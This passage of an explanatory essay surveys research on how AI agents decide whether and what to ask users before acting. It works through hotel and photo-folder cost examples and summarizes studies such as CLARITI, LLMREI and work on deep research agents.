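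A question can also lead users to state a requirement they don't have. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives the example of a student looking for housing. She wants low rent, no furniture and a trip to the university of less than ten minutes. Her best option is a studio five minutes away for 600 Swiss francs. The search tool first asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't mind, but answers "apartment" because she guesses that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The tool then favors an apartment 14 minutes away, or even one that costs 800 francs, over the studio.

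Viappiani and colleagues call her answer a "means objective", a goal someone adopts because they believe it will lead to what they actually want. They conclude that a system should let people state preferences about any attribute in any order, and should show them examples to react to instead of asking fixed questions. The feed interview is more flexible than the tool in their example, since users can decline to answer and the questions adapt. But the model still chooses what to ask about. Someone who wants to avoid arguments might ask for "factual" posts when the interviewer brings up tone, and so lose jokes they would have enjoyed.

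Language models also may not follow every requirement in a long specification. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models on requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Given a single requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time on average. Given 19 in one prompt, GPT-4o followed each one only 85.0% of the time. GPT-4o is older than the model behind the feed interview, and newer models may follow long lists better. The models also met many unstated requirements, so a user sometimes loses nothing by leaving a detail out.

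After the earlier study, Popowski and colleagues added the importance rating so that weaker preferences would affect the order of posts without excluding any. They also revised the interviewer's instructions and the way participants compared feeds. The result improved from 40% against 38% to 48% against 29%, but because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much the rating contributed. The first study was also small, so chance could explain some of the difference. The sports fan's experience suggests that the rating doesn't always work, since the specification still treated "preferred" leagues as the only acceptable ones. The researchers acknowledge that three levels are a crude way to record priorities, which can depend on circumstances and on one another.

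Viappiani and colleagues recommend recording preferences as "soft constraints", which measure how badly an option breaks a preference instead of just accepting or rejecting the option. For example, a person might want at least 30 square meters but tolerate slightly less. A home of 30 square meters gets no penalty, one of 28 gets a penalty of 0.4 and anything under 25 gets the full penalty of 1. A small home can still be the best choice if it is much better in other ways. The feed specification does something similar in words by describing which posts deserve each range of scores. An instruction to avoid certain posts entirely allows no such trade-offs, so it should be reserved for posts the user couldn't accept.

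The system could not have satisfied some requests, whatever the format. Participants often wanted posts from friends and family, but the system did not know who they were. Others wanted a particular mix of posts, which the system could not provide because it scored each post separately. A news post got the same score whether the feed already contained two news posts or twenty. A few participants received an empty feed.

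The system could have warned users about some of these problems. In the earlier study, eight participants complained of irrelevant posts in their interview feed. In four of those cases, the system had scored the posts in the interview feed much lower than those in the first feed, apparently because it had run out of posts that met the specification. This was evident from the scores before the participants saw any posts. The researchers suggest that a better system would tell the user when it can't find enough good posts. It could then ask which requirement to relax.

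### After the first session

Although the researchers showed the two feeds in random order, participants may have guessed which was which. A person who has just discussed local news with an interviewer will probably recognize the feed full of road work in Ohio. Some may have favored the feed they had put more effort into. The guidance group does not fully rule this out, because many people in it had put little effort into their second description.

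The study also measured satisfaction only once, immediately after participants saw the feeds. Popowski and colleagues point out that people's more specific preferences may change more from day to day, so a detailed feed could lose its appeal sooner. For example, someone who asks for a feed of one-line jokes one evening might be tired of it by the weekend.

Participants could correct the specification before the system built the feed but not afterward, so the experiment can't show how many corrections each feed would have needed or whether the interview would have saved any. El Malki and colleagues' study of Bonsai, whose users can edit their feeds at any time, gives some idea of how much people revise. Its 15 participants used Bonsai for a median of 11 days, building 36 feeds and regenerating them 103 times, or about three times per feed.

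Of the 15 participants, five were satisfied with their first feed after minimal edits, and four put considerable effort into improving theirs and thought it worthwhile. For the other six, the first feed did not meet expectations, and they either stopped using it or made a different one. Nearly all the participants were academics who used Bluesky regularly, so other people might revise less or give up sooner.

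One of those six had asked for posts from local people and from new accounts that their contacts followed, but Bonsai had no data on either. An interviewer that knew the system's limits could have told them this at the start. The participant also found so many posts by strangers overwhelming, which they might not have predicted in an interview. They eventually built a feed about print media and zines and enjoyed it more. More detailed questions about the first feed would probably not have led them to that idea.

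## Deciding whether to ask before acting

A Bluesky user who dislikes a new feed can delete it and describe another in a few minutes. If an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools) books the wrong hotel, the mistake takes longer to fix. The user has to notice it, cancel, chase the refund and search again, perhaps after the better hotels have filled up. This is called rework, the time and effort spent correcting or redoing a result that did not match the goal. An agent should ask a question first if the rework it can expect to avoid would take more time and effort than the question.

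An agent that is unsure what the user wants has three options. It can ask, it can act on an assumption and tell the user what it assumed so they can object, or it can act on an assumption without telling them.

### A hotel booking

Suppose a user asks for "a good hotel for the conference". The agent estimates a 0.7 probability that they mean near the venue and 0.3 that they mean cheap, and no hotel is both. A wrong booking wastes 60 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes 2. The user's answer is right only 90% of the time, because people sometimes misread questions, reply in a hurry or say something just to move on.

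If the agent books at once, it should choose a hotel near the venue. It will be wrong 30% of the time, so the user loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average. If it asks first, the user spends 2 minutes on the question and loses an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes to bookings based on a wrong answer, for a total of 8 minutes.

More generally, let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, e the probability that the user's answer is wrong, L the loss from a mistake and c the loss from asking a question. The expected loss is pL from acting at once and c + eL from asking, so asking is better when (p − e)L is greater than c. Here that means 0.2L must be greater than 2, so asking is better only if a mistake wastes more than 10 minutes.

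Designers can easily forget e. If they assumed that users always answer correctly, they would set the threshold at under 7 minutes. If users' answers are no more reliable than the agent's guess, asking is worthless however bad the mistake would be. This could easily happen when the user's goal is only partly formed, because the answer may itself be a guess.

The best choice also changes with how easily the user can undo a mistake and how much a question bothers them:

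| Situation | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a question | Average loss if the agent acts | Average loss if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 min | 2 min | 18 min | 8 min |
| Free cancellation, other rooms available | 5 min | 2 min | 1.5 min | 2.5 min |
| Expensive room, no refund | 600 min | 2 min | 180 min | 62 min |
| User busy in a meeting | 60 min | 15 min | 18 min | 21 min |

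If cancellation is free, the agent should just book. Sometimes it can arrange this itself by reserving a refundable room and asking afterward. If a mistake would lose the user 60 minutes, asking is worthwhile as long as it takes up less than 12 minutes. Few questions take that long to answer, but the interruption can easily use up that much time, and some users would rather fix an occasional mistake than keep answering questions. The agent may therefore be right to ask one user a question but not another who makes the same request.

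Stating an assumption can be better than either asking or acting without asking, if the user reads it. Suppose the agent writes that it will book near the venue unless the user objects, then waits briefly before paying. Reading the message takes half a minute, and correcting a wrong assumption takes 4 minutes. If the user catches a wrong assumption 80% of the time, the average loss is about 5 minutes, which is better than asking. If they catch it only half the time, the average loss is about 10 minutes, which is worse than asking.

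All this assumes the agent has noticed the ambiguity. If it doesn't consider that "good" might mean cheap, it will confidently book the hotel near the venue.

### What research agents do with vague questions

Deep research agents search for and read documents over many steps, then write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what these agents do when a question omits information. They first asked three junior researchers to use the agent DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks, rewording their questions whenever an answer fell short. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a period or population), 37% lacked a precise term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

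The researchers then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in questions from three existing benchmarks. They gave the complete and vague versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 using DR Tulu's tools, without warning the agents that anything might be missing. The table shows how the agents responded when the researchers removed every kind of detail they could. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

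| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only the scope was missing, no agent asked more than 1.7% of the time on any benchmark.

A language model scored every answer against what the complete question asked for. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions from 75 fields, removing all the details lowered average scores by 60% to 65%. On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by 26% to 53%. Leaving out scope and terminology generally lowered scores more than leaving out preferences.

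In the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, however, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims did not change significantly. The user therefore gets a well-sourced report that may answer a different question. For example, one question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who knew little about the subject might not notice the mistake.

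Some omissions did no harm. DR Tulu got full marks on a question about an eczema treatment whether or not the question mentioned how severe the eczema was. In another case, its score rose after the researchers replaced the names of two chemicals with vaguer words. An agent that asked about every missing detail would have wasted the user's time in both cases.

Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of the four kinds of vague question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, so the questions on which they stated an assumption would have been harder to begin with. The users also had no chance to correct the assumption, whereas in the hotel example stating one is worthwhile because the user can correct it.

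The study also doesn't show how much asking would have helped, because the researchers did not answer the agents' questions and score the reports that followed. The loss in quality is a rough upper limit on what good answers could recover, and real users might recover much less. The researchers created the vague questions by deleting existing details, so the goals behind them were fully formed. The three junior researchers, by contrast, added their missing details after reading a first report, and may have learned some of the technical terms from it. If the agent had asked them at the start, they might not have known what to say.

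The agents' searches may offer a way to detect missing information. When a question was vague, more of the agents' search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read so far, which suggests they were filling the gap with assumptions from their training. Wen and colleagues propose using this as a warning sign but have not tested an agent that stops to ask when it appears.

Two of the three agents were small models, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. The study also left out commercial research products whose searches outsiders can't inspect, and those products may ask more often.

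### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Some secondary accounts, including one from CFA UK, apply "more than twice as often" to a different comparison, between Claude's questions and users' interruptions. In discussing the result, Anthropic says only that the questions were more frequent than the interruptions.

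This pattern fits the rule, since a complex task leaves more room for wrong guesses and usually takes longer to redo. But a complex task also contains more decisions, so Claude could ask more questions without being better at choosing when to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers. It did not measure whether the questions saved work.

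Few of the stops were to clarify a vague request. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, and the most common were:

- offering the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- asking for missing passwords or other access (12%)
- getting approval before acting (11%)

The first group may include many decisions the user had not thought about until Claude raised them. If so, Claude Code stops more often to help people settle a goal than to recover details they forgot to mention.

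Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). An earlier question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but others were probably responses to mistakes nobody could have foreseen, and the data don't distinguish between these cases.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking can also be worthwhile before a reversible action, because a mistake that is easy to undo may still take a long time to find. For example, a programmer might spend an hour working out that a change to a file was wrong, even though undoing it takes seconds.

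### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs a model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can" when it is unclear what the user wants, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A model acting as an agent should be more cautious and aim to minimize irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This is close to the rule in the hotel example, though OpenAI gives no numbers.

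OpenAI also requires an agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. In one of its examples, a user planning a business trip to London gives the dates, the departure airport and the area for the hotel, and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant replies with a short plan that includes two details the user never mentioned, a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. A single question lets the user confirm several assumptions with little effort, but the user still has to read them all, and a mistake would be easier to miss in a longer list.

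In another example, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any they need. OpenAI considers it a violation to start deleting them right away, even though the user asked for that.

OpenAI tells its models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. According to Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule about stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which means a model can set it aside based on context, without an explicit instruction. The requirement to stay within an agreed scope has the highest level of authority, so users can't override it.

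OpenAI has updated the document twice since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the advice on asking or assuming in either update, although both included small edits that the notes don't describe. OpenAI puts more emphasis on acting in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling the effects on the outside world, and to balance that caution against finishing the task quickly.

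Anthropic puts more emphasis on asking. In its report on Claude Code, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to train their models to do the same. It describes this as a safety measure, because an agent that recognizes its own uncertainty can stop before a person has to intervene. But it advises against requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

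OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both want their models to check with the user before paying for an expensive hotel booking. They seem to differ more on small ambiguities. OpenAI tells its models to guess when a guess is safe, while Anthropic's short statement makes no exception for minor mistakes, though in practice Claude Code asks less often about simple tasks.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow these guidelines. In the study of research agents, GPT-5.4 answered most of the vaguest questions without asking anything or stating an assumption. Answering a vague research question causes no irreversible harm, so the guidelines may not have required the model to ask for clarification, but stating an assumption would have given the reader only one more sentence to read.

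### The case against routine questions

Many mistakes waste little time. A typical turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, lasts about 45 seconds. If the user can see the result that quickly and judge it at a glance, the agent may as well try something without asking first. Asking is more worthwhile when a turn will be long, and about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 40 minutes.

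The time spent answering questions also adds up. Suppose planning a trip involves ten small choices, each with the same odds as the hotel choice, but a mistake takes only 5 minutes to fix. Guessing all ten takes up 15 minutes of the user's time on average, while asking about all ten takes up 25. An agent that considers each question in isolation may treat 2 minutes as negligible and ask so many questions that they take longer than fixing the mistakes.

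Another risk, according to OpenAI, is that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. This habit can make important questions less useful. In the hotel example, if careless answers raised the error rate from 10% to 25%, the average time lost would be 17 minutes if the assistant asked, barely less than the 18 if it acted at once. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered just two questions spent less time checking the assistant's work.

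An agent sometimes asks users for information it could find itself. To choose a hotel, for example, it might only need to check the user's past bookings or their employer's travel policy. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to distinguish what they can find by searching from what only the user can tell them.

Other questions concern decisions that users would rather leave to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. For some decisions about how to do a task, such as which programming language to use, any reasonable choice may do.

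People also seem to want fewer checks as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to prefer to watch the work and correct it rather than approve each step in advance. Anthropic notes that this may suit programming unusually well, because programmers can test and compare results before releasing them.

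These are good arguments against asking by default, but most of them depend on the user noticing when a guess was wrong. A traveler will notice a hotel on the wrong side of town, but the reader of a well-cited report on the wrong kind of bleeding may never find out. Users who don't notice a mistake won't complain or ask for a correction, so a company that judged the harm from guessing by how often users reported mistakes would underestimate it.

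## Choosing what to ask about

An agent that has decided to ask about a hotel could bring up price, location, noise, parking or breakfast, and most of the answers wouldn't change its booking. It has to work out which topics might matter to this user and which of those are worth asking about. It can't rely on the user to name them all, because people who list what they want from a decision tend to leave out about half of it.

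### Objectives people forget to mention

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and the availability of electives. They checked the ones relevant to them and marked any that matched something they had already written. On average, the 62 students who completed the task checked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of these themselves.

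Many of the missing objectives were important. When the students ranked their objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. In a second study, executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with, and 35% had missed the most important one.

In a third study, people missed about half of their objectives even with more time and a decision they still had to make. The participants were 28 students looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later checked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed themselves 7.4.

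Checking a box is easier than remembering, though, and a list can suggest objectives that people didn't already have. A student who checks "allows me to meet interesting people" may have wanted this all along or may have just decided it sounded nice. The importance ratings don't show which, because people can sincerely value something they thought of a minute ago. Some items on the internship list also overlapped, such as "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". But Bond and colleagues thought the students matched their own objectives to the list generously, which would make the omissions look smaller than they were. The studies did not test whether people who missed objectives made worse choices.

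The paper also describes a case closer to an elicitation interview. In 1995, Keeney began helping Seagate, a maker of disc drives, define the objectives of its new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders and other groups they might have neglected, and sent them written lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive had named only 14. The executives agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. They had not necessarily each forgotten the objectives they didn't name, since a head of sales and a head of engineering may reasonably want different things.

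Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) also found, in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, that asking people whether they have missed anything barely helps them recover the objectives they forget. They had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship and then gave each student one of six prompts to add more. The table shows four of the prompts.

| Prompt | Objectives added, on average |
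|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| People typically list less than half of their objectives, and the missing ones are just as important; add any more you think of | 2.77 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| The same warning, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |

Most people seem to think their list of objectives is complete until someone tells them it probably isn't. The feed interview that Popowski and colleagues built ends by letting users add anything the questions missed, which is close to the weakest of these prompts. Warning users that their list is probably incomplete would take one more sentence. Demanding nine more objectives is riskier because it could fill a specification with unimportant ones, although the students rated their additions about as important as their original objectives.

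Categories added little once people had received the warning. In another experiment, the researchers gave some students four sample objectives at the start. After adjusting for those four, these students listed no more objectives than students without samples, and they later recognized more that they had missed (10.8 against 7.9). The samples all concerned the school's quality or reputation, which may have kept the students focused on those topics. An interviewer should probably let users say what they want before suggesting anything.

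### How much an automated interviewer finds

Users don't have to remember everything if the interviewer asks about the right topics. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested how well a language model does this in requirements interviews, where software analysts find out what a client needs. Their chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, interviewed students playing the owner of a hair and nail salon or a ski resort. The students had read a description of the business, from which the researchers had drawn up eight requirements for the salon and twelve for the resort.

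Over 33 interviews, the better of two versions fully uncovered 60.9% of the requirements and partly uncovered another 12.8%. It missed the remaining quarter or so, even though the students had already read about those requirements. The test was easy in one respect, because a real salon owner might not have decided how the booking system should handle late cancellations. But the owner would know the business far better than a student with a one-page description and would care more about the result.

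The better version had a three-sentence prompt to "bombard" the client with questions, but to ask only one at a time, or two on the same topic. The other version had detailed guidelines based on research into good interviews. Reviewers thought this version made fewer mistakes, such as asking overly long questions or failing to summarize at the end. But it found no more requirements, and two of the salon's eight requirements were not uncovered in any of its interviews, so a well-conducted interview can still leave out something important.

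The shorter prompt also produced more questions that depended on the conversation. About 60% of its questions followed up on the client's answers or introduced a new idea, compared with 43% for the longer prompt. This may have helped the chatbot find more requirements, although the difference in the number found was not statistically significant. Some of the new ideas came entirely from the chatbot, such as when it asked one client about adding appointment reminders or a loyalty program. The researchers noticed that such suggestions sometimes changed the direction of the interview.

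Korn and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human interviewers, but only on mistakes, and both made similar numbers. The humans were students in an earlier study who had some training in requirements interviews. The researchers did not measure what share of the requirements these students found, so the study can't show whether a person would have missed the same quarter. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

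### Details that matter and that users can supply

An interviewer can't ask about everything. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to find out which questions an agent could skip. They used reports of software problems because automated tests can show whether an agent has fixed the code correctly. They identified six kinds of missing information from experts' notes on 112 vague reports.

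The researchers then removed some of this information from fuller reports and gave 700 of the resulting versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how much each kind of information contributed using Shapley values, which average the effect of one piece of information over different combinations of the others. They turned the results into weights for training CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before the coding agent starts work. The table shows the weights and how often CLARITI and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 asked about each kind of information.

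| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What error occurs | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

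Error messages may be so useful because they often point to the faulty part of the code. But the estimates were imprecise, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than a firm ranking.

They also argue that the information people most often omit is not what the agent most needs. In one of the paper's tables, 65% of the vague reports lacked error information and 33% lacked the expected behavior, but the text swaps these figures. If the table is right, the most common omission was also the most harmful. Software versions are a better example, since only 3% of the reports lacked necessary version details, yet versions received the third-highest weight.

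A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. A user can usually copy an error message or look up which version of Python they have, but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. This test is rough because a real user might run a command to find an answer that wasn't in the report, or might have already closed the window that showed the error message.

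The researchers trained CLARITI with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Its questions scored well if the report didn't already answer them, the user could answer them, and they were specific to the problem and concerned information with a high weight. They didn't base the score on whether the agent fixed the code, because running the agent for every set of questions would have taken too much computing power.

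On 250 vague reports, the coding agent succeeded 22.4% of the time with no questions and 41.6% with the complete report. It succeeded 35.6% of the time with answers to GPT-5's questions, which averaged 5.1 per report, and 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's, which averaged 3.0. The difference is three reports, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions.

One user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI requested screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 also requested the versions, but its questions included whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting program's adjustable spacing, called "glue". Someone who only wanted a tidy PDF probably wouldn't know. For another report, GPT-5 generated only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI generated none.

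It's less clear why CLARITI worked. When the researchers trained it without answerability, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. But that version scored only slightly lower on answerability than the full one (0.341 against 0.373, where 1 means every question had an answer). GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.339 and still raised the success rate to 29.6%, so something else must also have gone wrong in the weaker version.

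The users in these tests were also simulated. A language model played the user and answered from the complete report. A simulated user doesn't get bored by the fifth question or answer it carelessly, so the study can't show how much real users would gain from fewer questions.

Some important details concern the system and won't appear in a list of the user's objectives. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. The user might not think to mention the card or the date because they assume the chatbot already knows about them. Asking how the user expects the chatbot to make the payment would expose the misunderstanding. None of the models in the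 paper's experiments asked about the user's goals without being told to.

### The most informative question and the most useful one

CLARITI's weights came from hundreds of test runs on one kind of task. An agent handling a new kind of request has no such data, but it can list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and work out what it would learn from each question.

A common measure of a question's usefulness is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured in bits and equals the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss, for example, has one bit of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question gains the most, one bit, when both answers are equally likely and the user answers correctly.

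Suppose a user says "tidy my photo folder", and the agent thinks of four things this could mean:

| What the user wants | Probability | Time lost if the agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Folders by date | 0.4 | 10 minutes |
| 2. Folders by event | 0.3 | 10 minutes |
| 3. Folders by person | 0.2 | 10 minutes |
| 4. Date labels, with every file left where it is | 0.1 | 300 minutes |

A user who wants the fourth option has a website that links to the photos. If the agent moves the files, the links break and the user spends five hours repairing them.

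The agent's uncertainty is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits. It could ask whether to organize the photos by date, which separates options 1 and 4 from options 2 and 3. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the answer would provide 1.00 bit of information. Or it could ask whether the files have to stay where they are, which separates option 4 from the rest. The answer is probably no, so it would provide only 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits, on average.

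The expected losses favor the less informative question:

- **If the agent asks nothing**, it should add labels and leave the files alone. This is wrong 90% of the time but wastes only 10 minutes, for an average loss of 9 minutes. Choosing folders by date, the most likely option, would lose 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 35 minutes.
- **If it asks about dates** and the user says yes, there is an 80% chance that they want folders and a 20% chance that they want labels. Labels are still the safer choice, with an average loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes. If the user says no, the agent should make folders by event, which is wrong 40% of the time and loses 4 minutes on average. The two answers are equally likely, so the overall loss is 6 minutes.
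- **If it asks whether the files have to stay** and the user says yes, the agent knows exactly what to do and loses nothing. If the user says no, it makes folders by date. This is wrong five times out of nine, for an average loss of 5.6 minutes. Since the user says no 90% of the time, the overall loss is 5 minutes.

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, even though confusing two kinds of folder matters much less than breaking a website. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the value of a question as the best expected result after hearing the answer minus the best expected result without it. Here the question about dates is worth 3 minutes and the question about moving files is worth 4, before subtracting the time it takes to answer. In the paper's example, someone wants a picture of a family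 having breakfast. An assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

The question about moving files is best if the agent can ask only one question, but if it can ask two, starting with the question about dates is better. If the user says yes to dates, the agent asks whether the files have to stay, and the answer settles what the user wants. If the user says no, no link can break, and the agent can guess between events and people. This takes 1.5 questions on average and leaves an expected loss of 2 minutes. Starting with the question about moving files leads to the same expected loss but takes 1.9 questions on average, because the user usually says no and the agent then has to ask about dates anyway.

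As in the hotel example, wrong answers make a question less valuable. If 10% of the people with a website forget about the links and say the files can move, the expected loss after that question rises from 5 minutes to 8. The question then saves only 1 minute, which is less than most people would need to read and answer it. An agent might do better to ask whether anything else uses the photos, since this could remind the user about the website.

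### How systems learn to choose questions

Unlike in the photo example, an agent handling a real request isn't given the probability of each reading, and the request can have far more than four. Bayesian preference elicitation handles this by estimating how likely the user is to want each option and updating those probabilities after each answer. The method is older than language models. Kunal Handa and colleagues combined the two in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), using a statistical procedure to pick the most informative comparison and a language model to put it into words. This makes the choice of question explicit, but a person or system first has to reduce the user's preferences to a manageable set of features.

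A more recent paper, *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), treats the whole conversation as a series of decisions. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the task the user has in mind and how clearly they can currently describe it. The assistant sees only the conversation, and at each turn it can ask something or commit to a task. In this model, as in the photo example about asking twice, a question can be valuable because it leads to a better question.

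In one test, a simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy" and becomes more specific as the conversation goes on. After each turn, the researchers have the assistant rank 15 possible products in a separate conversation, so that the list doesn't reveal the options. When the assistant commits to a choice, they check whether it ranked the right one first. Across 14 models, it did so 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The researchers ran the models with little or no reasoning before each reply, so the models may be capable of more.

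Fifty people also took the assistant's role for five shopping items, with users who started from a more definite request. The people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for a typical one. With so few conversations, the lead over the best model could be due to chance. But when the models read the people's conversations with users, the typical model's score rose to 49.5%. The models could work out what the user wanted from good questions and answers, but they were worse at asking the questions.

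Dai and colleagues then trained a small model on the shopping task, scoring it on how highly it ranked the right product, with a small penalty for each turn. The researchers measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, using the model's own confidence in each product. Before training, its uncertainty fell by 0.29 during a conversation, but it chose the right product only 15.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its uncertainty fell by only 0.15, yet it was right 23.6% of the time. A large drop in uncertainty could mean that the model had become confident in the wrong product, which happened in 53% of conversations before training and 19% afterward. Information gain is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and a system that tries to become certain as fast as possible may stop considering the right answer.

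Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered. The method needs complete descriptions to remove details from, but it doesn't need recorded conversations with people or ask the model for probabilities.

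When it could ask one question per missing detail, the model recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterward. When it couldn't ask anything, the training made almost no difference (14.8% against 13.6%), so the model had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might quit at any time, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

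The trained model also did better with people. In an experiment with 76 participants, each person looked at a picture, described it and answered questions for as long as they liked before the system generated a copy. With the trained model, the copies resembled the originals more closely, and participants answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90 and finished in an average of 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the conversations contained more words in total. The number of questions, including CLARITI's 3.0, is therefore an unreliable measure of how much work an interview takes.

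The training gave every missing detail equal weight, so the model never had to learn that in a furniture advertisement the table matters more than the food. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but those weights came from a language model that had no information about why anyone wanted the picture. Participants could look at the original picture throughout the conversation, so they could always find an answer, unlike someone who has asked for a picture of a family breakfast and not yet imagined the table.

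## Choosing the form of the question

An interviewer helping with a retirement toast may need to find out how frank it should be. It can ask in at least four ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Open question | What do you want people to remember about your friend's career? |
| Yes-or-no question | Should the toast mention your friend's difficult last year at the firm? |
| Invented test case | Would you say this line: "Last year would have finished most of us"? |
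| Multiple choice | Should the toast be purely cheerful, cheerful with one serious moment, or frank throughout? |

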